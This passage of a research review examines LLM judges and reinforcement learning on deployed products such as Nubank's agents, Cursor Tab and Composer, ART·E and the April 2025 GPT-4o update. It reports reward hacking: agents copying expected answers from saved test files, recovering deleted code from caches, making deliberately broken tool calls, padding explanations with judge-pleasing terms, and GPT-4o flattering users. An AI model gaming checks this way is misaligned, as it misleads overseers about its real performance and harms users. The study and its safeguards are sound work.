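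Jumani and Meyerzon describe Dropbox's work, and Gupta and colleagues describe Nubank's. *Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) describes the grocery assistant, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the failures.

| Report | What changed the agent's prompt | Who or what measured the result |
|---|---|---|
| Jumani and Meyerzon | GEPA | Not stated, probably judges |
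| Gupta and colleagues | Domain experts | Customers, in A/B tests |
| Herrera and colleagues | GEPA and an extension of it | A judge, on simulated chats |
| Wahi | Several language models in a loop | Judges and code, using human and model-made labels |

### From labelled chats to a new prompt at Dropbox

Dropbox began with human ratings. Evaluators read a small sample of the company's internal chats with Dash and rated five things: whether the agent followed the user's intent, addressed the request, used its tools well, obeyed instructions and chose the right context. They worked in a fixed order, first establishing what the user wanted, then checking the agent's searches, then checking whether the evidence supported the answer, and finally giving scores. They also wrote down their reasons.

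The team used GEPA and MIPROv2 to rewrite the judges' prompts so that the judges' scores came closer to these ratings. Sometimes the optimiser rewrote a whole prompt or adapted it to a different model, and sometimes it corrected a single fault, such as giving high marks to answers based on outdated documents.

GEPA then optimised Dash's own prompt, using scores and reasons from the tuned judges. It tried each new prompt on past internal chats. It produced six candidate prompts in the first two weeks, compared with five manual changes in the previous month. Automated checks also covered each candidate's structure, completeness and length before launch.

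### Who counted Dropbox's failures

After the launch, Dropbox reported 26% fewer incomplete answers, 13% fewer answers that missed a key part of the request, and 5.4% lower token use. Jumani and Meyerzon do not say whether people or judges counted the failures. Judges seem more likely, because they already assign codes for failures such as incomplete coverage, and because the improvement appeared within 24 hours, which would have given people little time to label enough answers. If judges did the counting, part of the 26% drop could come from answers that only look complete to them.

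Dash's answers became 9.8% shorter on average, which is evidence against the simplest kind of reward hacking, since an agent can often make an answer look more complete by making it longer. The token figures also do not depend on a judge's opinion, although they measure cost rather than quality.

Dropbox compared the old and new prompts on the same examples and tested the differences for statistical significance. But its account leaves out the sample size, how often the judges agreed with people, and the share of answers that were incomplete under the old prompt. A 26% reduction in incomplete answers could mean a fall from 20% to 14.8%, which would help about one user in 19, or from 2% to 1.5%, which would help about one in 190. If each prompt were tested on a separate sample, an 80% chance of detecting the larger fall would require about 830 answers per prompt, and the smaller fall would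 require about 9,900.

Human labels for a blind sample of answers from both prompts would show whether the 26% holds.

### Nubank's judges

Nubank's card delivery agent helps customers whose bank cards have not arrived. Gupta and colleagues built five judges for it, each with one pass/fail question. Three operations analysts labelled every example and explained their decisions, and the majority verdict counted as correct. GEPA then used the labels and explanations to rewrite the judges' prompts. The table shows accuracy on held-out examples, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

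| What the judge checks | Labelled examples | Always giving the commoner verdict | Hand-written prompt | GEPA's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card reissue | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Delivery address collected | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Delivery data checked | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Concise reply | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The paper gives no accuracy for the fifth judge, which checks whether the agent fully resolved the case.

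The address judge improved most. Its hand-written prompt had about 12 lines, and the judge often failed the agent for not asking for an address when the customer didn't need a new card. GEPA's version has about 80 lines and takes the judge through a series of questions: whether the customer needs a new card, whether Nubank will post a physical one, and whether it will go to the address on file. If the address is new, and only then, the judge checks that the agent asked for every necessary detail.

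That judge got 24 of its 27 test examples right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 96%. The paper reports much narrower intervals, but they measure only how much the result varied when the researchers repeated the test on the same examples. The delivery-data judge was wrong 27% of the time on a much larger test set.

Gupta and colleagues do not state how closely human raters must agree before Nubank trusts a judge, though they mention a kappa above 0.8 as an example of high agreement. The kappa figures they publish compare models with one another. On card reissue, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 to 0.745 after GEPA rewrote the prompt, and kappa between GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95. These figures show that the new prompt is clearer, but the models could still agree on wrong verdicts. All seven models came from OpenAI, and in Yue and Vance's experiments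 even judges from different laboratories shared many mistakes.

### Prompts edited by people, results measured on customers

At Nubank, GEPA wrote the judges' prompts, but domain experts edited the agents' prompts. They divided each prompt into parts, such as step-by-step routines and tool descriptions, and kept a separate version history for each part. If a judge reported that the agent had skipped an address check, the team found the part responsible, corrected it and ran the judges again. The team dropped versions with poor scores and released the others, first to 1% of customers and then to more.

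Nubank's satisfaction score, from a survey after the chat, is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service (promoters) minus the percentage who would not (detractors). The self-service rate is the share of cases the agent resolves without a human. The table gives the changes in points from A/B tests on five agents and the remaining gap to Nubank's expert human staff.

| Agent | Self-service rate | Satisfaction score | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
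|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Credit limit | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Product explanation | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

Having both measures helps because an agent could raise its satisfaction score by passing every difficult case to a person, but this would lower its self-service rate. Four of the five agents improved on both measures. The fifth agent's self-service rate fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to failed requests to the model.

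New tools, which a prompt optimiser cannot add, probably account for much of the rise in both card delivery measures. The first version could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to a person, whereas later versions could track a delivery and order a replacement card. A customer with a lost card will naturally prefer an agent that can send another one. The tests support having people use judges to find faults and screen out weak versions, but they do not show that automatic optimisation works.

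Editing prompts by hand can also make an agent worse. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe five versions of Nubank's card management agent, which succeeded the card delivery agent and handles more kinds of request. They tested each version on simulated customers and had a judge count unnecessary transfers to human staff. One manual revision raised these from 22.4% of chats to 34.0%, and another raised them from 28.8% to 34.0%. The team revised the fifth version's prompt using simulated examples, and its rate was 16.0%.

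Nubank then tested the card management agent against the older card delivery agent with real customers. The card management agent's satisfaction score was 36.7 points higher (95% interval 32.8 to 40.6), and its self-service rate was 4.9 points higher (4.1 to 5.7). The test did not include the versions that the judge had rejected, so it does not show whether customers would also have preferred the fifth version.

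### How well judge scores predict satisfaction

If judge scores predict customer satisfaction, a team can test many changes before exposing customers to them. Gupta and colleagues tested this by plotting the judges' average failure rate against customer satisfaction for eleven card delivery versions, V0 to V10. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. Compared with V0, V8 and V10 had the largest falls in failures, about 20 to 25 points, and the largest rise in satisfaction, 37 points. V6 barely improved on either measure.

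The new tools may explain much of this pattern too. An agent that can reissue a card fails fewer of the judges' checks and pleases more customers, so judge scores and customer ratings would rise together even if the judges could not distinguish a good prompt from a mediocre one. Nubank also used the judges to exclude weak versions, so nobody knows how customers would have rated those.

The correlation may also not hold for prompts written by GEPA. Nubank's experts were trying to fix faults that mattered to customers, whereas an optimiser keeps any change that raises the scores.

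Alcobaça and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between the judges' scores on simulated chats and the same judges' scores on real chats, across four versions of the card delivery agent. This correlation doesn't involve satisfaction. The simulated and real scores ranked five of the six pairs of versions in the same order. With only four versions, a random ranking would do at least that well one time in six.

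The comparison also shows that the results depend heavily on how customers are simulated. With the same judges, a simpler simulator, in which a language model played a customer from a short description, produced a correlation of −0.09. V4 came last in its tests, although it was the best version in real chats. The better simulator was not very realistic either, since its customers typed a median of 111 words per chat, compared with 19 for real customers. An optimiser using such tests could fit the prompt to unusually talkative customers, even with an excellent judge.

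In a later experiment, Nubank replaced GPT-5.2 in the card management agent with an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In simulated chats scored by the judges before the switch, the open model failed the information retrieval check 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2, but it left fewer conversations incomplete (22.6% against 37.6%). The team then carried out what it calls prompt optimisation to reduce the retrieval failures. In the A/B test that followed, the self-service rate rose by 8.8 points and satisfaction did not clearly change.

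This is the closest Nubank comes to testing an optimised agent prompt on customers. However, the model changed at the same time as the prompt, and the paper doesn't say whether a person or a program revised the prompt. The judges did help the team find a weakness before it reached customers.

### Optimising several prompts together

DoorDash's grocery assistant consists of several agents. If a customer asks for her usual groceries for under $25, an orchestrator agent divides up the work, and others search for products, choose items and adjust quantities. Each agent has its own prompt, and a mistake by one may show up only several turns later, in another's work.

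Herrera and colleagues graded whole conversations with pass/fail checks in four areas. Shopping counted for half of the score, personalisation and safety for a fifth each, and conversation for a tenth. The judge first decided which checks applied, then looked for evidence in the trace. For example, it counted an item as bought only if the trace confirmed that the agent had selected it or added it to the cart.

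The team used GEPA to bring the judge closer to human labels. The paper's text reports a rise in agreement from 84.1% to 91.4%, but one of its tables shows a rise from 88.5% to 93.5%, and the difference is not explained. Agreement was lowest on personalisation, at 80.2% after tuning. An optimiser could also easily exploit the judge's mistakes there, because people may disagree about how closely an agent should follow a customer's habits.

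The researchers compared two ways of improving the assistant. In the first, they used GEPA to optimise each agent's prompt separately, against a short rubric for that agent's job. The item-selection rubric, for example, covered whether products had the requested attributes and whether substitutions were acceptable. Every agent improved on test examples except the one that searched for customers' preferences, whose new prompt seemed to have overfitted.

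Separate optimisation cannot easily repair faults in how the agents work together. The product agent may follow its instructions perfectly and still choose the wrong bread because the orchestrator never mentioned that the customer avoids gluten. The second method, called MAMUT, therefore changes several prompts at once:

1. It takes a sample of past conversations and uses the judge to find failures.
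2. It proposes changes to the whole set of prompts.
3. It runs the conversations again. If the assistant's new action means the same as the old one, the simulator reuses the real customer's next message. Otherwise, a language model plays the customer.
4. It keeps the changes if the judge's score improves on held-out conversations and safety does not get worse.

The table shows the share of checks passed on 238 held-out conversations.

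| Area | Prompts optimised separately | Prompts optimised together |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 79.0% | 85.0% |
| Personalisation | 80.2% | 87.0% |
| Conversation | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Safety | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Overall, weighted | 77.1% | 84.7% |

The overall 84.7% is a weighted average of the four areas, not the share of customers who would have received the right groceries. If each conversation counted as one independent pass or fail in each area, chance could produce differences of about seven or eight points between the columns. Only the safety gain is clearly larger than that, although differences due to chance may be smaller in practice because both sets of prompts were tested on the same requests.

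MAMUT also had an advantage in this comparison because it optimised the full rubric used to measure the result, whereas the separate searches optimised shorter rubrics. The gain may therefore reflect a better fit to the judge as well as better coordination. The paper reports no human ratings of conversations produced with the optimised prompts and no test on real customers. It also omits the assistant's score before optimisation, so it does not show how much either method improved on the original prompts.

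Tests with other scoring methods do support the worry about optimising agents separately. In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) extended GEPA to teams of agents, editing one agent's prompt at a time and using the whole team's result as feedback. On average, this improved scores on seven of nine reasoning, coding and tool-use tasks. However, the changes ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16, depending on the task and how the team was organised. Gains also became harder to achieve as teams grew.

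Bai and Shi used each benchmark's own scoring, so a judge's preferences are unlikely to explain the losses. They did not test MAMUT, but their results make it plausible that a team of agents needs joint optimisation. How much joint optimisation helps a grocery customer remains uncertain.

### A broken judge with a lower error

Wahi ran prompt optimisers for several months in 2026 and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Nine of his ten test suites covered contracts and compliance, and the tenth covered code quality. He is the sole author, the systems are private and all the models came from one family. He recorded the failures as he came across them, so his results don't measure how common they are.

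In one failure, an early optimiser was tuning a judge that rated software from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. The optimiser rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then returned prose without any ratings. The system could not parse this, so it recorded a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the placeholder prompt as the best.

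For example, suppose people rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, while the judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the programs correctly but scores each one a point too high, so its average error is 1. A judge that gave every program a 3 would have an average error of only 0.5, but its scores would not separate good programs from bad ones. If the team used that second judge to optimise an agent, every version would get the same score.

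Dropbox avoids this problem with its relevance judge by counting an unreadable answer as completely wrong. But that rule can also reject good work. In another of Wahi's runs, a new prompt asked the agent for a list of findings instead of a single object. The findings were correct, but the scoring program was written for the old format and crashed. A team can handle both cases by counting unreadable outputs separately and investigating them before comparing scores.

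### A wrong label and a borrowed vocabulary

In another case, the judge was correct but the label was wrong. A program converted contract reviewers' decisions into labels by looking for a particular phrase in the records. If the phrase was missing, the program marked the clause as acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore labelled one agreement compliant even though required tax clauses were missing.

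The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the label was wrong, so the judge marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its work. Comparing the labels with the reviewers' comments could have exposed the labelling error, which a more accurate judge would not have fixed.

A judge compared the agent's explanation of each violation with a human reviewer's explanation, and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of those terms. This vocabulary trick did not depend on mistakes in the labels. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise in identifying violations.

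Some of the explanations that newly passed may have deserved to pass all along, since Wahi also describes a judge that failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. In that case, the new wording corrected some of the judge's wrong rejections without making the agent any better at finding violations. The compliance suites were also small, with at most 19 cases each. In a suite of that size, 23.1% can only mean 3 out of 13, and 80.0% cannot come from 13 cases, so the two figures probably cover different sets of cases.

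Precision revealed the problem because it did not depend on how the agent worded its explanations. The refund agent's owners could use the same kind of check. If the judge's marks for "claims supported by tool results" rise sharply while the number of refund dates that match the payment records stays the same, the agent has probably learned to write more convincingly.

### Six attempts to improve a judge

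Wahi also tried to make the code-quality judge agree more closely with its reference scores. The table gives the results on 54 software directories. A match means the judge's score exactly equalled the reference score.

| Round | Change to the judge | Matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
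| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for leaks in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

In the sixth round, the rubric stayed the same, but the judge had to write its reasons before giving a score. When the score comes first, the explanation may only justify that score. Other researchers had already recommended putting the reasons first, and the change takes little effort to try.

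The evidence for it here is still modest. Five more directories matched than in round 5, and three more than in round 1. Even if five scores became correct and none became wrong, luck alone would produce a change that lopsided about 6% of the time. The fall in average error makes a real improvement more likely, but Wahi tested each version only once.

He concludes that rewriting a rubric helps only up to a point and that constraints on the form of the output work better. Nubank's results suggest a narrower conclusion, because GEPA raised accuracy on delivery data by 15 points just by rewriting the judge's prompt. Nubank's judges answered specific yes-or-no questions and had human labels with explanations, whereas the code judge had to choose one of five scores for broad qualities. Rewriting may help more when people can state exactly what the judge got wrong.

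The reference scores for the code judge are also a problem, because most of them came from another language model. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. The model rated the other 39, after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average.

This affects the most striking result, in which agreement fell from 80% on a tuning set of 15 directories to 51.9% on all 54. If the tuning set consisted of the directories that engineers had rated, the judge matched the labels on 12 of those 15 but only 16 (41%) of the other 39. Overfitting to the small tuning set is a likely cause, but the change from human to model-made labels may also have contributed. The result is a good reason to test a judge on fresh examples, although it doesn't show how far agreement would have fallen if people had labelled those examples too.

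### Safeguards and the failures they miss

Wahi's final system separates the tasks of proposing, approving and applying a change. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews it. None of them can run tools or change the prompt directly. A fourth agent runs the tests and applies edits that have passed every check.

Each edit first goes through mechanical checks, which the Teacher cannot overrule. These reject an edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions (five if the diagnosis calls for a larger restructuring), tells the agent to open files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. After the Teacher approves an edit, the system reruns the training cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

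The system also sets some cases aside before optimisation begins. It withholds these cases, and any information about individual failures on them, from the models that propose and review edits. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this result his one defensible sign that an improvement carries over to new cases, but 10.5 points is only two more passes. Suites with fewer than 20 cases, which include all the compliance suites, have no held-out set.

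Wahi also deliberately includes test cases that no agent can pass honestly, and investigates any perfect score. The idea came from a mistake in a 47-case contract suite, where one case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. One agent passed all 47 cases because it had found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. Without access to those files, it passed 32. In six suites, agents scored 100% when they copied answers and between 35% and 89% when they had to do the work.

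Each safeguard works against some failures and misses others:

| Failure | Check most likely to catch it | Why a higher held-out score could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Empty judge prompt | Test of the output format | The default rating applies there too |
| Inverted label | Comparison with reviewers' comments | Held-out labels can contain the same error |
| Vocabulary trick | Precision against human labels | The same judge grades the explanations |
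| Copied answers | Impossible case | The agent can copy those answers too |

An impossible case would not have exposed the vocabulary trick, because a pass rate of 80% does not trigger an audit. The mechanical checks might also have missed it, since one ordinary instruction can tell an agent to use certain words. To catch this kind of failure, the team needs a measure that does not come from the judge.

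Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, the system rejected or reversed changes 13 times. Six of these were edits that had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review but then lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is strong evidence for testing edits even after they pass review. It also fits the earlier experiments in which reading a prompt revealed little about how an agent would behave.

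The total of 13 overstates how much harm the safeguards prevented. Two rejections were for too many examples, which Wahi attributes to mismatched rules, since the model's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed one. The list also includes the empty judge prompt as an automatic rejection, but elsewhere in the paper the system promotes that prompt and only a person notices.

The Teacher has the usual weaknesses of a judge. After a rejection, the model that drafts edits can try again up to three times with access to the Teacher's objections, so a later draft may suit the Teacher better without being a better edit. Wahi limits the number of attempts partly for this reason, but acknowledges that the limit does not solve the problem.

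Reviewing a proposed edit takes little compute compared with testing it. In the only run with complete cost records, diagnosis, drafting and review used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases used about 45 million. A team could therefore have several people or models review every edit with little extra compute, but testing each edit on twice as many cases would nearly double the total token use.

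## Field reports: reinforcement learning on products in use

Several companies have described how they trained the models behind their products with RL, and most report clear gains. But the companies usually measured those gains with the same kind of signal they had used as the reward, so the results cannot rule out reward hacking. In the best-known failure, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in April 2025 that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered them. The reward was an imperfect proxy that included users' own ratings as well as automatic scores.

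### ART·E, an email agent trained with a judge

OpenPipe, which developed RULER, built ART·E, an agent that answers questions from an email inbox, such as when a colleague plans to move to Portland. The agent can search the inbox, read an email and give a final answer. Corbitt describes the project in a conference talk, *How to Train Your Agent* (2025), and ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025) summarises OpenPipe's longer account.

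Few people would hand over their private email for training, so OpenPipe used about 500,000 emails from Enron, an energy company whose correspondence became public during legal proceedings. A language model read small batches of these emails and wrote questions whose answers were in them. After removing questions that no real user would ask, OpenPipe had about 4,000 questions left, from 20 inboxes for training and 8 for testing.

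This method also produced a reference answer for every question, so the judge only had to decide whether the agent's answer matched it. That is much easier than grading an answer from scratch, but the team still had to adjust the judge until it was consistent about which differences counted as errors. Corbitt gives no figure for the judge's agreement with people.

Most of the reward came from answering correctly. The team added about eight smaller components, two of which Corbitt explains. One was a bonus for using fewer turns. The other scored a wrong answer much lower than an admission that the agent could not find the answer. For example, if a correct answer scored 1, an admission 0 and a wrong answer −1, the agent would do best to answer only when it was more than 50% likely to be right.

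OpenPipe trained ART·E from Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, using GRPO with batches of 12 questions and four attempts at each. The final run took less than a day on one GPU and cost about $80, and the project took an experienced engineer about a week. Training raised the model's accuracy from about 40% to 96%, compared with 90% for OpenAI's o3, the best of the models tested without this training. A thousand searches cost $55 with o3, $8 with o4-mini and roughly $0.80 with ART·E.

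The rise from 40% is too large to be chance, but the lead over o3 is less certain. OpenPipe tested the model on 100 questions at a time during training. If the final comparison was the same size, o3 made ten mistakes and ART·E made four, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. OpenPipe also built the reward from the same judge-based test it used to compare the models, which gives ART·E an advantage if the judge has quirks. The reference answers limit this advantage, since a persuasive answer with the wrong date still does not match them.

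Corbitt also reports that ART·E invented fewer answers than any of the untrained models. A model can achieve this by refusing more often, as Yue and Vance's models did under strict judges. But ART·E cannot have refused often, because 96% of its answers were correct, which leaves only 4% for refusals and mistakes combined.

ART·E is a demonstration, and neither account mentions tests with people searching their own email. It shows that RL against a judge can work well on a narrow task with known answers. A refund agent's judge has no known answers to compare against when it grades matters of taste.

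### Exploits in OpenPipe's projects

In an early version of ART·E, OpenPipe gave partial credit for taking more turns, to encourage the agent to explore the inbox. The model learned to repeat its last tool call until it reached the ten-step limit. It was exploiting a simple count of turns in the reward, not the judge. The final version rewarded fewer turns, and the trained agent averaged almost one turn fewer than o3.

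A colleague of Corbitt's trained a model on Connections, a puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. After about 40 steps, the reward rose sharply. The model had put every word in every group, and the checking code gave it a perfect score because it didn't count the words in each group.

Corbitt trained a model to write titles for Hacker News, a site where readers vote on links. The reward came from a second model that he had trained on past titles and their votes to predict what readers would like. The titles improved for about 1,000 steps. Then the reward jumped again, and the model began giving every article the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce". Corbitt added a judge that checked each title for claims the article didn't support. He says this "worked great", but gives no figures.

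All three exploits were obvious once someone read the outputs. No one could have told the Connections trick from a real breakthrough by looking only at the rising reward.

### Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on the behaviour of its users. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

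The company wanted the model to stay silent when it could not guess what the programmer would do next. Jain gives a simplified reward for this: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's reward only if p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and jumps to other parts of the code.

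GRPO compares several attempts at the same request, but a programmer normally sees only one suggestion at a time. Cursor used a more basic method, the policy gradient, which can learn from single attempts:

∇J(θ) = average of ∇log π(a|s, θ) × R(s, a)

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, R is the reward and θ is the model's weights. Each update makes an action more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. The formula holds only for actions sampled from the current model, so after every update Cursor must release the new version to users and collect fresh data. A round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

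The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to 487.

That is useful, and it is what Cursor rewarded. However, Cursor measured it with the same accept rate it had trained on, and Jain does not describe a randomised comparison. Pressing Tab shows only that a suggestion looked right at the time, so a subtle bug that the programmer accepts earns as much reward as a correct line.

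### User responses in Cursor Composer

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor uses reinforcement learning to update Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights and can release a new version about every five hours. Before release, Cursor runs each version on its own tests, including a set of coding tasks called CursorBench, to check that nothing important has got worse.

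In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. The A/B design makes this better evidence than Tab's before-and-after figures. However, Jackson and colleagues do not give sample sizes or margins of error, and the first two measures are again user responses of the kind Cursor rewards.

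Cursor also describes two exploits. In one, Composer sometimes made tool calls that the software could not run, and Cursor at first discarded those examples. The model then learned to make a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. With Tab's simplified numbers, an attempt with a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

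The second, subtler exploit arose because part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. The agent could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more of them, and the share of responses with an edit fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

A team that tracked only the share of edits users kept could have missed the second problem. If an agent attempts only safe edits, users will probably keep a larger share of them, even though they have to do more of the work themselves.

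Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users, because people trying to finish a task notice when the agent fails. They add that if the reward measures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. The argument is plausible when an edit breaks a program, because the programmer will usually find out soon. It is much weaker for mistakes that users like, because the reward then measures what pleases them when they give the rating.

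### Resolved cases in customer support

Fin, a customer-support agent from the software company Intercom, is the product here most like the refund agent. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) says the company moved almost all of Fin's English chat and email conversations to its own model, Apex 1.0, in March 2026. Fin was then resolving nearly two million customer issues a week. According to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Intercom trained the model with RL on real resolution outcomes, and Fin AI Group lists GRPO among its methods.

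One large customer in the games industry saw its resolution rate rise overnight from 68% to 75%, which cut the share of unresolved conversations by 22%. The timing suggests that the new model caused the increase, but Intercom chose this customer as its example and reports no control group. Fin's product page says a newer version, Apex 2.0, has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer invented claims than Apex 1.0. Apex 2.0 also has a stronger base model and new training data, so these figures do not show how much RL contributed.

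Another Fin model, Apex for Procedures, handles requests that take several steps. Fin reports that it produces 15% more confirmed resolutions and 37% fewer invented claims than Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Fin sells this product and does not explain how it counted resolutions or invented claims.

Fin is right to report invented claims alongside resolutions, because rewarding resolutions alone could encourage an agent to invent claims. Suppose the refund agent promises the money by tomorrow, and the customer thanks it and closes the chat. The shop records the case as resolved, and RL makes the agent more likely to repeat the promise. The money may arrive five days later, after the customer has written in again. A reward based on whether the customer returned within two weeks would catch the mistake, but the shop would have to wait two weeks for each score.

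### Rewards from rules

Companies can avoid both judges and user ratings if code can check the result. Ramp Labs trained an agent to find information in spreadsheets, where many questions have an exact answer such as a date, an invoice number or an amount in cents. In *Scaling enterprise agent performance with reinforcement learning via verifiable feedback loops*, Scale AI used 506 expert-written examples to train a model to turn an insurer's questions into database queries. Both tasks are narrow enough for a program to do most or all of the grading.

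Rules can still have gaps, as the Connections puzzle showed. The blog Random Chaos describes a more elaborate case from the training of Composer 2.5. Cursor removed features from existing programs and rewarded the agent for reimplementing them so that the original tests passed. The agent instead recovered details of the deleted code from leftover cache files and compiled Java programs. ZenML's summary of a discussion among Cursor's researchers adds that tests may cover too little of a program and do not measure how well the code is written.

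### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with RL on a mixture of rewards. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists some of what these rewards assess: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The April 2025 update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. It also included newer data and changed how the model used memory.

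Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of honesty or their interests.

A small invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Let w be the weight on user ratings:

score = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user rating

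Suppose an honest reply gets 0.9 from the main reward and 0.5 from users, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.25, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.80 against 0.68. With w at 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 against 0.70. If w starts at zero and two separate changes each add 0.25, only the two together would put the flattering reply ahead.

OpenAI's offline tests before release, including tests of behaviour, generally looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its change of tone. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose to follow the positive results despite the testers' unease and released the update, which it later described as the wrong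 call.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI's usual A/B measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies and patterns of use. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do so in the test too. The testers' impressions were more independent, though vague.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a more dangerous case, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote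 affirmations that celebrated hunger.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its second, on May 2, described the rewards, the tests and the decision to release the update. Willison (2025), who had criticised the first statement as thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Neither statement gives a rate of sycophancy before or after the update, so they do not show how large the change was or how much of it came from the thumbs data.

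OpenAI also changed its release rules. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts could now block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

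The episode is too old to show much about how sycophantic current models are, but it remains strong evidence that a reward based on feedback from real users can go wrong at a large company with several layers of testing.

### Judges and users as sources of reward

In most of these reports, the result came from the same kind of signal as the reward:

| Product | Main or added reward | Reported result | Source of the result |
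|---|---|---|---|
| ART·E | Judge with reference answers | 96% correct, o3 90% | Judge with reference answers |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 28% higher accept rate | Accepted and rejected suggestions |
| Cursor Composer | User responses | Edits kept 2.28% more often | User responses in A/B tests |
| Fin Apex 1.0 | Resolution outcomes | 68% to 75% for one customer | Resolution rate |
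| GPT-4o update | Thumbs ratings, added to other rewards | Users liked it, then OpenAI withdrew it | Ratings and other user data in A/B tests |

A judge can grade eight attempts at the same request at little expense before a customer sees any of them, and a company can rerun the judge on old traces to compare two versions of its agent. But the laboratory experiments showed that a policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

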